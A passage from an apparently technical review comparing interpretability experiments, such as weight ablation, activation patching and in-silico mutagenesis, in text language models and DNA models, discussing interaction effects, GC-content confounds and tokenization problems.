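*Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) compares the two fields more directly, because it reports the same internal edit in 16 text models and six DNA models. The edit zeroes one row of an MLP's output weights, chosen because it produces unusually large activations. Each row writes one number in the residual stream, so zeroing it removes that contribution on every input. The effect on a model's loss ranged from a slight improvement to an increase of 699%. In 20 of the 22 models, zeroing the chosen row had a larger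 effect than the median for five random rows from the same layer.

They tested pairs of rows in two of the models:

| Increase in loss | First row removed | Second row removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DNABERT-2 (DNA)** | 0.022 | 0.006 | 2.040 |
| **SmolLM2-1.7B (text)** | 287% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

In DNABERT-2, removing either row alone has little effect, but removing both does damage, as with two copies of a motif. In the text model, removing the first row alone does severe damage, but removing the second as well makes the damage disappear. A cancellation like this could come from a programming error, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the test with separately written code. They got the same numbers but don't know the mechanism.

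In the same layer of SmolLM2, one other pair of rows did somewhat more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, and another pair did somewhat less, so one pattern should not be treated as typical of DNA and the other as typical of text. The findings also come from only two models, so they show that strong interactions occur in both fields but not how common they are.

Damage inside a DNA model can also look like a biological finding. In GENERator, a model that writes DNA, zeroing one row lowered the GC content of the generated sequences from 42% to 31%. When Tzanakakis and colleagues instead replaced the row with a random one, scaled to raise the loss by the same amount, the GC content fell in much the same way. The drop came from damage to the model, regardless of what the row had learned, so it is not evidence that the row controls GC content.

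### Editing words instead of bases

A full ISM scan is practical in DNA partly because there are only four bases. The IOI prompt about John and Mary has 14 tokens, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257. Trying every single-token substitution in that prompt would take about 700,000 runs, most of them on nonsense text, compared with 42 runs for a sequence of 14 bases.

Researchers therefore tend to delete or mask a word, or to choose one sensible substitute. Deleting a word can easily make the text ungrammatical. For example, removing the second "John" leaves "... went to the office, gave a book to". In 2021 Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal argued that such text is off-distribution for a model trained on complete sentences, so part of the change in output is due to the unusual input. They addressed this by including incomplete text in training. The NTv3 results suggest that this approach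 has a limit. NTv3 had seen masks in training, but they were not neutral, because the model had learned to associate them with one of its tasks.

Small edits that keep the prompt natural avoid much of this difficulty. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares prompts with and without a cue, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. Editing the prompt shows whether the cue changes the model's answer. To find the heads responsible, the study copies each head's output at the answer position from the run without the cue into the run with it. Because it patches only that position, the two prompts don't have to line up token by token elsewhere.

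The heads that attended to the cue often did not have the largest effects when patched. Of the attending heads listed for three of the models, only one ranked in the top eight by patching effect. Attention predicted causal importance poorly here too, as Kendiukhov argues it does in single-cell models.

Tokens can also complicate edits to DNA. Nucleotide Transformer splits DNA into six-letter tokens, so changing one base replaces the whole token with another of the 4,096 possibilities. DNABERT-2 uses tokens of varying length, so a single mutation can change the number of tokens, and later positions in the clean and corrupted runs then no longer line up. GENERATORv2 also uses six-letter tokens. Bjerregaard and colleagues found that the effect of surrounding DNA on the model's preference between two versions of a base depended partly on where the base fell within its token.

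### Site or subject?

Some failures clearly depend on whether the edit is made to the input or inside the network. Only an internal edit can come too late in the network to affect the readout, as may have happened in Geneformer. With internal edits, it is also hard to work out what the edited part does, and a biological subject helps only a little. *MINTS* compared all 144 heads of DNABERT-2 with the motif of the protein CTCF across 51,249 sequences, and no head met the project's thresholds for a motif detector.

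GC content can confound studies of DNA whichever method is used. It affects ISM, and it affected the patched heads and ablated features in DNA models just as easily. Text has its own misleading patterns, but a researcher moving from language to DNA would have to learn to control for GC content.

Interactions and the lack of a neutral replacement value are problems for both input edits and internal edits, in biological models and in language models. The experiments that use each method in the other field do not show that either problem is worse in one field, because they use different measures and the models differ in size, architecture and training.

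Whether an edit produces off-distribution data depends on both where the edit is made and whether the data is DNA or text. Single-letter ISM stays close to natural data because it edits the input and because any base can replace any other. Editing a DNA model's internal activations loses this advantage, and so does deleting words from a sentence.

Experimenters can check Geneformer's prediction about silencing a gene by silencing that gene in the laboratory. They have no equivalent check for removing 20 of the model's attention heads, because they cannot build a cell that corresponds to the altered model.
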